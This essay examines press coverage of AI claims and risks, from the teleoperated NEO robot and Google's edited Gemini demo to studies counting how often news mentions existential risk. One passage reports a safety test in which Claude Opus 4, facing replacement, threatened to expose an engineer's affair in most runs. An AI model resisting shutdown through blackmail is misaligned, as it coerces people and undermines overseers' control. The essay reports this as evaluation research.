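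Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal had tried the robot and could answer both questions. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes her account of NEO taking two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly falling over while closing a dishwasher, all with a person controlling it. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, was open with her about this and said the company needed such sessions to train the robot. Journal readers therefore learned about the human operator in launch week, and the information was available to every outlet that covered NEO afterward.

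*NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) copied one of 1X's sentences almost word for word but changed "automates" to "the goal of NEO is to automate", which made the claim true. On October 30, Fortune (2025) ran a piece from the newsletter Morning Brew reporting that NEO had done none of the Journal's tasks by itself. The next day the same site published Coacci (2025), which opened with the claim that AI was coming for cleaners' jobs. That claim went well beyond 1X's announcement, and nothing in Stern's test supported it.

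Skeptics also went beyond the evidence. DroneXL (2025) reported that every task required a remote operator. This was true of the chores Stern saw in her test, but 1X had also promised that NEO would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights on its own from the first day, and her test did not show that it couldn't. Daring Fireball called the product a scam and predicted that it would never achieve any practical autonomy, which nobody could have known in 2025.

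The doubts about timing have proved fairly accurate. In *Home robots can already walk* (July 2026), Vargas praised NEO's touch-sensitive hands but wrote that the robot still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Computerra reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* that NEO was on sale but still relied on an operator in a headset, which was the "awkward catch" in the headline.

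Far more people see robot makers' videos than read the coverage. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten promotional videos from six robot makers and found that three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. Five had no statement either way. The sample is tiny and the site is little known, but anyone can repeat the check. 1X's post of its NEO launch video had about 69 million impressions, and the text of the post did not mention autonomy or operators.

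### Google's duck and OpenAI's theorems

Software demonstrations raise the same problem, since viewers cannot see what somebody typed. On December 6, 2023, Google launched its Gemini model with a six-minute video in which a person drew a duck, hid a ball under a cup and made hand gestures while a voice commented without hesitation. Under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that Gemini had been given still pictures or that the prompts were typed rather than spoken.

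A Google blog post for developers, published the same day, gave the real prompts. In the video, Gemini seems to recognize rock, paper, scissors just from watching a hand, but in the blog post it receives three photographs together and a typed question with the hint that it's a game. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson got Google to confirm how it had made the video, and her column appeared on December 7. The BBC then reported that Google had admitted editing the video to make it look better. TechCrunch called the demonstration "faked", which is a little harsh, because Google maintained that the answers were real, though shortened. But Google had let people believe they were seeing a system follow live video, which is much more impressive than interpreting three photographs with a hint.

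A general reporter has almost no chance of telling, without help, whether a company has exaggerated a mathematical result. OpenAI's 2026 press release on the mathematical achievements of its model Astra impressed mathematicians at first, according to a September column in MIT Technology Review. On closer study, they found the results less new than they had seemed. Some accused OpenAI of plagiarism, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a statement suggesting that the company had used and credited other people's work improperly. Hundreds of mathematicians signed a warning that technology companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate, and asked policymakers not to rely on press releases and popular articles alone.

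These complaints were about novelty and credit, not whether the mathematics was correct. A computer can check a proof line by line, but only people who know the literature can judge whether the central idea had already appeared in someone else's paper. General coverage can leave out the mathematics entirely. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026) summarizes the column, the accusations and the mathematicians' warning. It reports that experts were impressed at first and less so later, but doesn't name a single theorem or explain what had impressed them.

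### When the danger is part of the announcement

In the cases so far, companies wanted people to admire what their systems could do. In three other announcements, companies also said their systems might be dangerous.

In February 2019, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news, impersonation and spam. Some reporters had early access. The Guardian tried the program on the opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and wrote in its headline that the program might be "too dangerous to release", a phrase that OpenAI's post did not contain. The British paper Metro wrote that the AI was so powerful it had to stay locked up for the good of humanity.

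OpenAI had described how people could misuse a text generator, but Metro's coverage made the program itself sound like a threat that had to be contained. In November 2019 OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The release got much less attention. The outcome made later warnings easier to mock, though it doesn't prove that the original caution was silly, because nobody knows what an immediate release would have led to.

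The blackmail story of May 2025 came from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a long technical document about the model's abilities and risks. The launch post was mostly about programming. In the test, the model worked as an office assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails showing that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails indicated that the new system shared its values.

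Anthropic said it had designed the scenario so that the model could only resort to blackmail or accept its replacement. Given more options, it said, Opus 4 was much more likely to choose milder ones, such as pleading with managers by email. TechCrunch's headline was that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", which sounds as if it had happened to real engineers. The BBC's headline also left out the limited choice, but its article included it. Because the company supplied the caveat and the headlines omitted it, this case looks more like the 18 percent of health stories that exaggerated a careful release than the 81 percent that followed an inflated one.

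The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 was much more prominent. Anthropic claimed "a leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave access only to selected organizations, with up to $100 million in credits to repair important software. Some readers accepted these claims. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentioned the announcement and then stated as fact that the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Others dismissed the announcement just as quickly. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a reaction that it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not test the model.

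One outside body, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was able to test Anthropic's model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially at simulated attacks with many stages. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, compared the results with Anthropic's claims and concluded that the question was still open, because the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Quinn could check and qualify the claims only because an independent body had tested the model.

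A fuller assessment came two months later, when the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and examined the two halves of Anthropic's claim separately. On exploiting known flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Some skeptics had seen little difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they had relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos or on tests that were too easy to separate the two models.

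Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on looking for them, and older models might have found many of the same ones. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Much of the other evidence came from Anthropic or partner companies it had chosen, although curl's maintainers, who were unenthusiastic, were in the program too.

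Anthropic was right about Mythos's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, and may have been right about its ability to find them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, released an explainer video about Mythos within days of the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later considered the charge that he and the press had been too alarmist, and put himself at "50/50" on it.

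### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives his definition as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype about the technology it attacks. Vinsel was objecting to critics who accept a technology's marketing claims and merely recast the promised benefits as dangers. Software that supposedly reads emotions from faces is a good example. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act reflected concern about mass emotional manipulation, which would require the software to work, until campaigners drew attention to the harm it was actually doing.

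Most people now use "criti-hype" for companies that advertise their products by warning about them. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism" and complains that journalists repeat the warnings without asking for evidence. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), talk of human extinction might make a company's technology sound powerful, attract investors, get its executives invited to advise on regulation, and draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. Media companies benefit too. In autumn 2026, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made the same criticism of that September's extinction warnings.

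It is less clear that the advertising works. For *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, the media-measurement firm Carma examined 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that OpenAI had 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies, while Anthropic, the company most associated with warnings, had 4 percent. This is weak evidence, since ChatGPT is much better known than Claude and the count ended before Mythos. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal claims more directly. It argues that technology executives probably dominate debates about AI because they were already rich and influential, and that a wider range of possible dangers is, if anything, a reason for stricter regulation now.

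A disclosure can help a company and still be true. Evan Greer, the director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, has no AI system to sell. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she says that nobody can really trust anything the industry's "self-interested billionaires" say, but that people should believe them when they call the technology dangerous. She is treating the speakers' honesty and the technology's danger as separate questions.

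Still, a company's motive to issue a warning makes the warning weaker evidence. If a company would announce a danger nine times in ten whether or not the danger were real, its announcement should not change anyone's mind. If it would announce a real danger nine times in ten but a false one only three times in ten, the announcement should triple the odds that the danger is real. A reporter therefore needs to find out how likely the company would have been to say the same thing if it were false.

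The most useful question is whether people the company neither chose nor paid can repeat the result. How much the company gave up also matters, though this can be hard to judge. OpenAI gave up very little by withholding GPT-2, because it had no product to sell. Anthropic presumably lost some sales by restricting Mythos, but being one of the few with access may also have appealed to large customers. A result is also more credible if the company reports conditions that make it less dramatic, as Anthropic did with the blackmail test, and if rivals' systems do the same thing. A month after the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic published a similar test of 16 models from several companies, and most of the leading ones resorted to blackmail at high rates. These results are poor advertising for Claude, though someone determined to see them as marketing could say they promote AI in general.

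All this takes more time than a launch-day story allows, and some journalists would rather avoid such claims. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow, in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now, not on hypotheticals. This is excellent advice for covering a $20,000 housekeeping robot, but reporters who applied it to long-term risk would hardly cover the subject, even when the person giving the warning had nothing to sell.

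## What counts of newspaper articles show

Most newspaper coverage of AI already followed Warzel's advice in the year before ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues found that 90 percent of the articles in their sample were mainly about the present, and only five were entirely about the future. A content analysis includes the dull stories as well as the famous cases, which give a different impression. It can seldom show why reporters wrote the stories that way.

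### From a rare subject to a daily one

The earliest counts are dated because they cover years when the press hardly wrote about AI. In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the computer scientist who had organized the Asilomar panel, published a study of 30 years of the New York Times, beginning in 1986. They found that AI coverage rose sharply from 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. Worries about losing control of AI also grew toward the end of the period. Coverage can stay optimistic while worries grow, because more coverage leaves room for both enthusiasts and worriers.

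Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, extended the search to five newspapers. They found 2,485 articles from January 2009 to September 2018 that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence", most of them in the Times, and had three graduate students code 399. Business was the main topic of about 35 percent of those and came up in 66 percent. Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit (53 percent) than a risk (48 percent). Ethics was a minor subject until 2018, when its share rose to 27 percent of articles, from 8 percent in 2017.

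The coders also rated how specific each article was about the risks it mentioned. Articles were fairly specific about misuse, lost jobs and privacy, more so than about any benefit. They were much vaguer about threats to human existence and about technology running out of control. Articles that mentioned extinction tended not to explain how it would happen, so they tended to fail the mechanism criterion above, even when they didn't mock the risk.

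Cools and colleagues later analyzed US newspapers from 1985 to 2020, using frames that ranged from AI as a gate to heaven to AI as Frankenstein's monster. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) lists their study among several that found mostly positive coverage, centered on progress and the economy. Another later study, by Nguyen and Hekman, examined 11 years of US and British news. It also found that coverage discussed benefits more than risks, but the tone became gradually more negative during the 2010s. Coverage in their sample peaked in 2018.

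Nguyen and Hekman also found that a few specialists wrote much of the coverage. Cade Metz, who had reported on AlphaGo for Wired, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in their sample, or about one in fifteen. So the numbers may change because a few reporters changed their minds or their jobs. Most of these studies also rely heavily on the New York Times, which published 1,475 of the articles that Chuan and colleagues found.

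### Industry news and industry voices

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets in 2018. According to the Oxford Martin School's press release for the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, on subjects from running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Twelve percent mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a product was meant to solve.

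The release also says that a third of the articles drew on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times as many as drew on government and nearly twice as many as drew on academia. But Brennen and Nielsen write in their own summary that a plurality of *sources* came from industry, which is a different measure, because one article may quote an executive and four critics. The 33 percent figure suggests that reporters turned to companies more than to anyone else, but it may not be the share of articles that drew on them.

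American reporters chose their sources in a similar way. Chuan and colleagues found a business source in 65 percent of the articles they studied and a scientist in 29 percent. The same scientists often appeared repeatedly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a 2019 study of US and British news in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the space.

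Counts of quotations leave out the journalist, who writes most of the article. Zai and colleagues had eleven coders read 1,588 articles published from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality paper and one tabloid in each of four countries: the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The coders noted who had put forward each frame. Journalists put forward 63 percent of the frames, business people 13 percent, scientists nearly 12 percent and politicians 3 percent. Excluding journalists, business people supplied 36 percent of the frames and scientists 31 percent, so industry's lead was much smaller than in the British study. Reporters had a lot of freedom in framing a company's story, and some used it to add their own doubts.

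### A year of disappointment

Vicsek and colleagues coded 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, a year in which attention to AI was low. By their count, the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal wrote very little about AI until 2015. Coverage then climbed to a peak in 2019, declined, and surged in 2023. Of the 208 articles, 100 come from the Journal.

Of the 208 articles, 46 percent stressed benefits more than drawbacks, and 37 percent did the reverse. In the Journal, articles that stressed benefits outnumbered those that stressed drawbacks by more than two to one, while in the Post 50 percent stressed drawbacks and only 29 percent benefits. The most common complaint was that AI didn't work very well, and 53 percent of the articles mentioned its shortcomings. Roughly a quarter raised bias or inequality. Only five mentioned massive job losses, which is surprising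 after a decade of predictions that robots would cause them.

Most articles contained no hype rhetoric, and most contained no disappointment rhetoric, Vicsek and colleagues' term for language about how AI had failed to live up to earlier promises. Disappointment rhetoric was more common than hype, took up more of the articles in which it appeared, and sometimes appeared in the headline. A Times article of July 2021 presented IBM's Watson, once the company's most famous AI system, as "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris". Hype was usually limited to a sentence or two and connected with someone from industry who was developing the product.

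The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people) almost never appeared. When they did, writers tended to criticize them as unrealistic. In June 2022, for example, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team, wrote an opinion article in the Post urging engineers to build useful systems "rather than claiming they're creating über-intelligence". By contrast, the Post columnist Christine Emba wondered that week whether people had created something they could not govern. But only a few articles in the sample mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

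By the definitions used here, this was fringe treatment, mostly through omission. It was not necessarily careless, since Watson had disappointed its customers and Gebru and Mitchell were well-informed critics. But Vicsek and colleagues point out that articles that cover today's faults and leave out the future may lead readers to assume that the technology will stay much as it is. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after their sample ends, and regular readers of these three newspapers would have had little warning of it.

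### When only the inventors speak

The study's most useful result is that articles citing only invested sources were far more positive than the rest. The table gives numbers of articles, calculated from the published percentages. The last row includes articles that cited nobody.

| Sources cited in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 37 | 11 |
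| Invested sources and others | 115 | 53 | 37 |
| No invested source | 41 | 5 | 29 |
| Total | 208 | 95 | 77 |

If the reporters behind the first 52 articles had each also quoted someone with no stake in the system, and their articles had then turned out like the 115 in the second row, about 24 of the 52 (46 percent) would have been mainly positive, instead of 37. The total number of mainly positive articles would have fallen from 95 to 82, or from 45.7 percent of all articles to about 39 percent. Mainly negative articles would have risen from 77 to about 83. Under these assumptions, adding an independent source to a quarter of the articles would have been enough to eliminate the lead of positive articles over negative ones.

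That calculation assumes that the choice of sources determines the tone, which the study doesn't prove. The tone may also depend on the newspaper. When Times reporters cited only invested sources, 38 percent of their articles still stressed costs, because the reporters supplied the criticism themselves. In the Journal, the figure was 7 percent. The Journal is also more positive in general, so if it relied on invested sources more often than the other papers did, some of the pattern would come from the paper itself. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because even if all 52 articles had come from the Journal, its overall rate of 58 percent would produce only about 30 mainly positive ones.

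A more serious problem is that the event being covered affects both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the product's maker, and one covering a wrongful arrest will call the lawyer. Activists appeared in only eight articles, of which seven were mainly negative, and politicians or officials appeared in 35, of which 22 were mainly negative. These sources may have made the articles critical, or reporters may have called them because something had gone wrong. A reporter who has already decided that a gadget is wonderful may also not look for a skeptic.

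Researchers could test this by collecting every article about the same hundred product launches and, for each launch, comparing reporters who called an outsider with reporters who didn't. Even then, more skeptical reporters might be more likely to call an outsider, which could explain any difference in their articles.

### Danger language after ChatGPT

The studies so far cover the period before ChatGPT, and most of them cover papers that charge for access. Ryazanov and colleagues instead used 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from the six months before the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the six months after it. The average number rose from 132 a month to 842. (The paper's abstract describes this as a tenfold increase, but the figures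 give a little over six.)

Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation its words describe. "Warn", for instance, implies somebody who gives a warning and something they warn about. They picked out 19 kinds of situation that involve danger, such as attacks, weapons, theft, fear and risk. The share of articles with at least one of these rose from 37.7 percent to 44.8 percent. Because coverage also grew, the number of such articles on the sites rose from about 50 a month to about 377.

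The rise in the percentage slightly overstates the change, because articles also mentioned AI more often after the launch (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which gave them more chances to mention danger. The proportion of all labels that involved danger is a better measure, and it rose by about a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent. Warnings roughly tripled as a proportion of all labels.

Danger language also appears in stories where AI reduces a danger, such as one about software that catches thieves. To separate these uses, two of the researchers read 200 sentences containing danger language from each period. The share presenting AI as a source of danger rose from about a third before ChatGPT to about two thirds afterward, while the share in which AI reduced some other danger fell by half. The largest increase was in broad or unspecified threats, from roughly 15 percent of the sentences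 to 29 percent. Mentions of crime and cheating also became more common. Unspecified threats are hard to test and explain, so much of this coverage expressed more worry without being more informative.

Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves ChatGPT caused the change. ChatGPT was the obvious reason for much of the extra coverage, and most of the sites mentioned it in at least half of their AI articles after the launch. But other events in those six months, including some warnings, may also have contributed.

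### Whether the press hypes AI

People cite these studies as evidence both that the press hypes AI and that it is cautious. The two claims are mostly based on different newspapers in different years. Brennen and Nielsen studied British outlets in 2018, close to the peak of the first wave of interest, while Vicsek and colleagues studied American papers during the dip that followed. Even within the American sample, coverage was favorable in the Journal but critical in the Post.

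Studies also define hype differently. If the Journal ran a sober article about a retailer that had cut its costs with a chatbot, and the only person quoted worked for the retailer, Brennen and Nielsen would count it as an industry story, while Vicsek and colleagues would count it as mainly positive but free of hype rhetoric. Both would be right, but a careless reader could cite the first result as evidence that newspapers promote AI and the second as evidence that they don't. Vicsek and colleagues also require rising attention, so they would not have counted even constant superlatives as hype while coverage was falling. Other scholars include frightening predictions, which they call "doomsday hype", and they would find more of it after ChatGPT's release than before.

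The choice of articles also affects the result. Some researchers look only at articles about the future, which are more likely to contain grand expectations. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 41 percent of the articles compared the present with the future, and the great majority of these expected improvement. An analyst who looked only at those articles would have concluded that the press was optimistic.

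Finally, people and software may disagree about the same article. Zai and colleagues analyzed their articles both by hand and with software that groups words into topics and scores their sentiment. Both methods found that the most common frame was progress, but the human coders found mostly positive positions on it, while the software found mostly negative ones. The software misses context, including who is arguing for what. An enthusiastic report on an AI system that detects cancer, for example, contains many words about disease and death. The software also greatly overestimated how much politicians had to say, because an article can name a politician without giving his opinion. For questions of tone, hand coding and any results that people have checked by reading are more trustworthy.

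The elite American press was therefore not hyping AI in 2021 and 2022, at least if hype means extravagant promises. The evidence better supports the claim that much of the press treated AI as business news and often left it to others to raise questions about it.

### How much coverage mentions long-term risk

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the best available measure. The researchers gathered English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They excluded dubious sites and lost most of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853. The AI model GPT-4o then listed every harm reported in each article, and found at least one in 16,312 articles.

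Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms into categories by hand, with an alpha of 0.97, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The existential risk category covered human extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI whose goals conflict with human interests, so it is close to long-term risk as defined here. It appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles that reported any harm.

Long-term risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of all the articles about AI. Societal harms, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 51 percent of the articles that reported harm, and violations of legal rights, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, in 33 percent. Environmental harm appeared even less often than extinction, at just under 2 percent.

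The decimals make these figures look more precise than they are. Overall, GPT-4o agreed only moderately well with the human coders, and the researchers kept the six categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases the humans had found. In some of these, more than a third of its labels differed from the humans'. The sample also excludes articles behind paywalls or in other languages. A range of 1 to 5 percent is a safer estimate than 2.8 percent for the share of AI articles that mentioned the risk, although that range is a judgment and not a calculated margin of error.

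The other studies used different measures, and the answer depends heavily on what they divided by.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues, 2009–2018 | Articles with "threats" of any kind as the main topic | 34 of 399, or 8.5 percent |
| Vicsek and colleagues, 2021–2022 | Articles that mention a threat to humanity's existence | "A few" of 208 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Articles that mention AGI | About 1.9 percent, before and after ChatGPT |
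| Ryazanov and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Sentences about existential risk, among sentences with danger language | About 11 percent before, 17 percent after |
| Allaham and colleagues, 2022–2024 | Articles that mention existential risk, among those that report harm | 7.2 percent |
| Allaham and colleagues, 2022–2024 | The same articles, among all those about AI | 2.8 percent |

In the results from Ryazanov and colleagues, existential risk rose from 11 to 17 percent of the sentences with danger language. Among sentences that presented AI as the danger, however, its share fell from about a third to about a quarter because other fears grew faster. With only 200 sentences from each period, neither change is very secure. The number of articles that mentioned AGI rose from 15 to 100, but their share stayed the same. News readers who felt in 2023 that talk of extinction was suddenly everywhere were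 right that there was more of it, but AI coverage as a whole had grown about as fast.

A mention is also a low bar, since a joke about the Terminator in a product review may count as much as a long explanation. The 2.8 percent is therefore roughly an upper limit on serious treatment, and the real share is most likely lower. None of these studies measured whether reporters questioned informed people on both sides or returned to the subject later.

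The samples also end by October 2024, except for Carma's count from 2025, which did not measure risk. These percentages therefore can't be applied to 2026, least of all to the weeks after the extinction warnings that September.

### Left and right

In the 27-country study, long-term risk appeared in 9.1 percent of right-wing outlets' articles that reported harm and 6.8 percent of left-wing outlets'. Europe and the Middle East had the highest shares, at 9 percent, and Africa the lowest. The share for right-wing outlets in Australia and its region was 23 percent, but this figure is unreliable. Allaham and colleagues warn that such outlets are barely present in that part of the sample, and their percentages are consistent with as few as three articles out of 13.

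In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked more closely at politics. They sorted harms from 12,385 articles in six countries into seven categories from a list compiled at MIT. South African outlets wrote most about economic and environmental harm, which appeared in 45 percent of their articles. British and Australian outlets wrote most about criminals and propagandists who misuse AI.

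In the United States, 43 percent of right-wing articles dealt with deliberate misuse, compared with 36 percent of left-wing ones. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36 percent of right-wing articles and 25 percent of left-wing ones. The two sides disagreed about who the victims were, so the higher figure doesn't mean that conservative reporters cared more about racial bias. Right-wing articles often complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, or that Google's image generator had shown the founding fathers as people of color. Left-wing outlets covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect.

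The outlets under these labels are an odd mix. The right-wing group consists largely of commentary sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters. NewsBusters exists to find liberal bias in the media, so its finding of such bias in chatbots is unsurprising. The largest contributor to the left-wing group is Mashable, which mostly covers technology and entertainment. Forbes and Fortune, with far more articles than either group, count as center-right. The comparison therefore offers some evidence about partisan websites but little about what most conservatives or liberals read.

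The second study has no separate figure for long-term risk. It puts AI systems that pursue their own goals in the same category as those that simply make mistakes, and that category appeared in 20 percent of the American articles that reported harm. Within it, left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots and weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote more about machines that might annihilate humanity. The 20 percent is therefore not the share of American coverage devoted to extinction, since most of those articles were about chatbots that got something wrong.

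## Why long-term risk was treated as a fringe subject

Until at least 2024, only a few percent of AI articles mentioned long-term risk. Journalists and scholars have suggested several reasons. An editor in 2015 could easily have acted on all of them, but each would probably produce a different kind of coverage.

| Explanation | What coverage should look like if it is right |
|---|---|
| The risk has no victim, date or picture | Bursts of stories after dated events, then silence |
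| Politicians and other elites were not debating it | Coverage follows what powerful people argue about, whatever the public thinks |
| It sounds like science fiction | Many film references, and little explanation alongside them |
| Experts disagree, and reporters can't tell who is right | Quotations from both sides, with little testing of either |
| The claims are weak | Reporters examine the arguments, reject them, and change their minds only when the evidence improves |

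Hardly anyone has asked editors directly why they treated long-term risk as a fringe subject. The media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt came closest, but she asked AI reporters nearly the opposite question, why coverage had become so alarming. She describes the interviews in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

### No victim and no date

The pattern of coverage fits the first explanation fairly well. In the master's dissertation *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) found 196 articles on AI as a threat to humanity in British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's launch, most of them dealing with it only in passing. The number peaked in May 2023, when prominent researchers and executives were issuing warnings. Interest then declined. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reports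 that by March 2026 people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties.

The lack of a date seems to matter more than the lack of a victim, because frightening stories attract readers even without victims. Weiss-Blatt notes that a Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's site the day it appeared. A Guardian writer reported that his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as his article on best cases. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker told her that people are naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news. If editors had only wanted readers, they would have run such stories much earlier.

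But a dated event isn't enough either. Fortune (2026) compared three researchers who resigned from AI companies and posted warnings online. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in two days, and Jacob Coxon's, on leaving Anthropic that September, passed 100 million within days. Each gave reporters a name, a date and a quotable warning, yet the number of views differed enormously, though views don't measure news coverage. Fortune suggested that the politics had changed more obviously than the argument had.

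### What powerful people were arguing about

An older theory of the American press gives politics a central role. In *The Uncensored War* (1986), a book about coverage of Vietnam, the media scholar Daniel Hallin divided ideas into three spheres. The journalism professor Jay Rosen draws them as a doughnut in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009). The hole is the sphere of consensus, where journalists see no need to quote opponents. The doughnut itself is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and debates in Congress. Journalists try to be balanced there. The sphere of deviance lies outside the doughnut and contains views that "journalists and the political mainstream of society reject as unworthy of being heard". Reporters leave these views out or present them as radical or impossible.

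This model describes fringe treatment well but doesn't do much to explain it, because it can't predict which views will end up outside the doughnut. Rosen thinks journalists often make these decisions without noticing, and that a subject can change spheres without any announcement. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) came close to announcing such a change for AI in June 2023, a week after leading executives and scientists signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. It acknowledged that experts might not agree about the danger, but said that because they were debating it, journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question.

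The political scientist W. Lance Bennett offered a theory that is easier to test. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), he proposed that journalists "index" the views they report to the range of views in mainstream government debate. He examined 2,148 New York Times articles and editorials on Nicaragua from 1983 to 1986, when President Reagan wanted money for the contras, rebels who were fighting the country's left-wing government. The news stories contained 889 opinions on this policy. US government sources supplied 604 of them, and only 139 came from other Americans, many of whom were running for president.

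Until 1986, a majority in the House of Representatives had mostly resisted Reagan's requests. That year, after a campaign accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism, the opposition collapsed and the House voted for military aid. Polls still showed that a strong majority of the public opposed the aid, but the Times, despite its liberal editorial page, almost stopped reporting opposition from outside government. Bennett had noticed a similar silence about El Salvador. When he raised it with the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress stopped talking about it.

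If AI coverage works the same way, extinction stayed out of the news because politicians weren't arguing about it. The timing roughly fits, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking Congress for regulation in the same month that British coverage peaked. But politicians put forward only 3 percent of the frames in the four-country study by Zai and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reporters take their range of views from parliaments. Counting executives and famous scientists as the relevant elite could rescue the theory. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* notes that decades of research have found that reporters turn to official and elite sources, including on science and technology. This version is more plausible but also harder to refute, because almost every warning that gets coverage comes from somebody important.

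The theory may also apply less well outside the United States, and Sabry (2017) describes its limitations there in *Unamerican Views*. Nobody appears to have tested it on long-term risk, though a researcher could count mentions of the subject in Congress and articles about it each month, and see which rose first. Interviews would probably be less useful. Bennett expected journalists to defend their choices in the language of professional responsibility, since most of the time they "just know" what is news.

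Both theories also come from a time when a few outlets reached nearly everyone. Rosen argued that the internet had weakened journalists' power to decide what counts as legitimate, because readers could now find each other. Hallin replied that he wasn't sure online opinion was any closer to what the public really thinks. Coxon's post fits Rosen's account better than Bennett's. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it turned an "esoteric debate" into a question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. But it isn't entirely clear that the post led and politicians followed, because a British member of parliament had introduced a bill on superintelligence the day before.

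### Skynet

Films give long-term risk the imagery it otherwise lacks. The British journalist Tom Chivers reviewed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, for the Telegraph. He later recalled that most people in the media hadn't really understood the book and had compared it with Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

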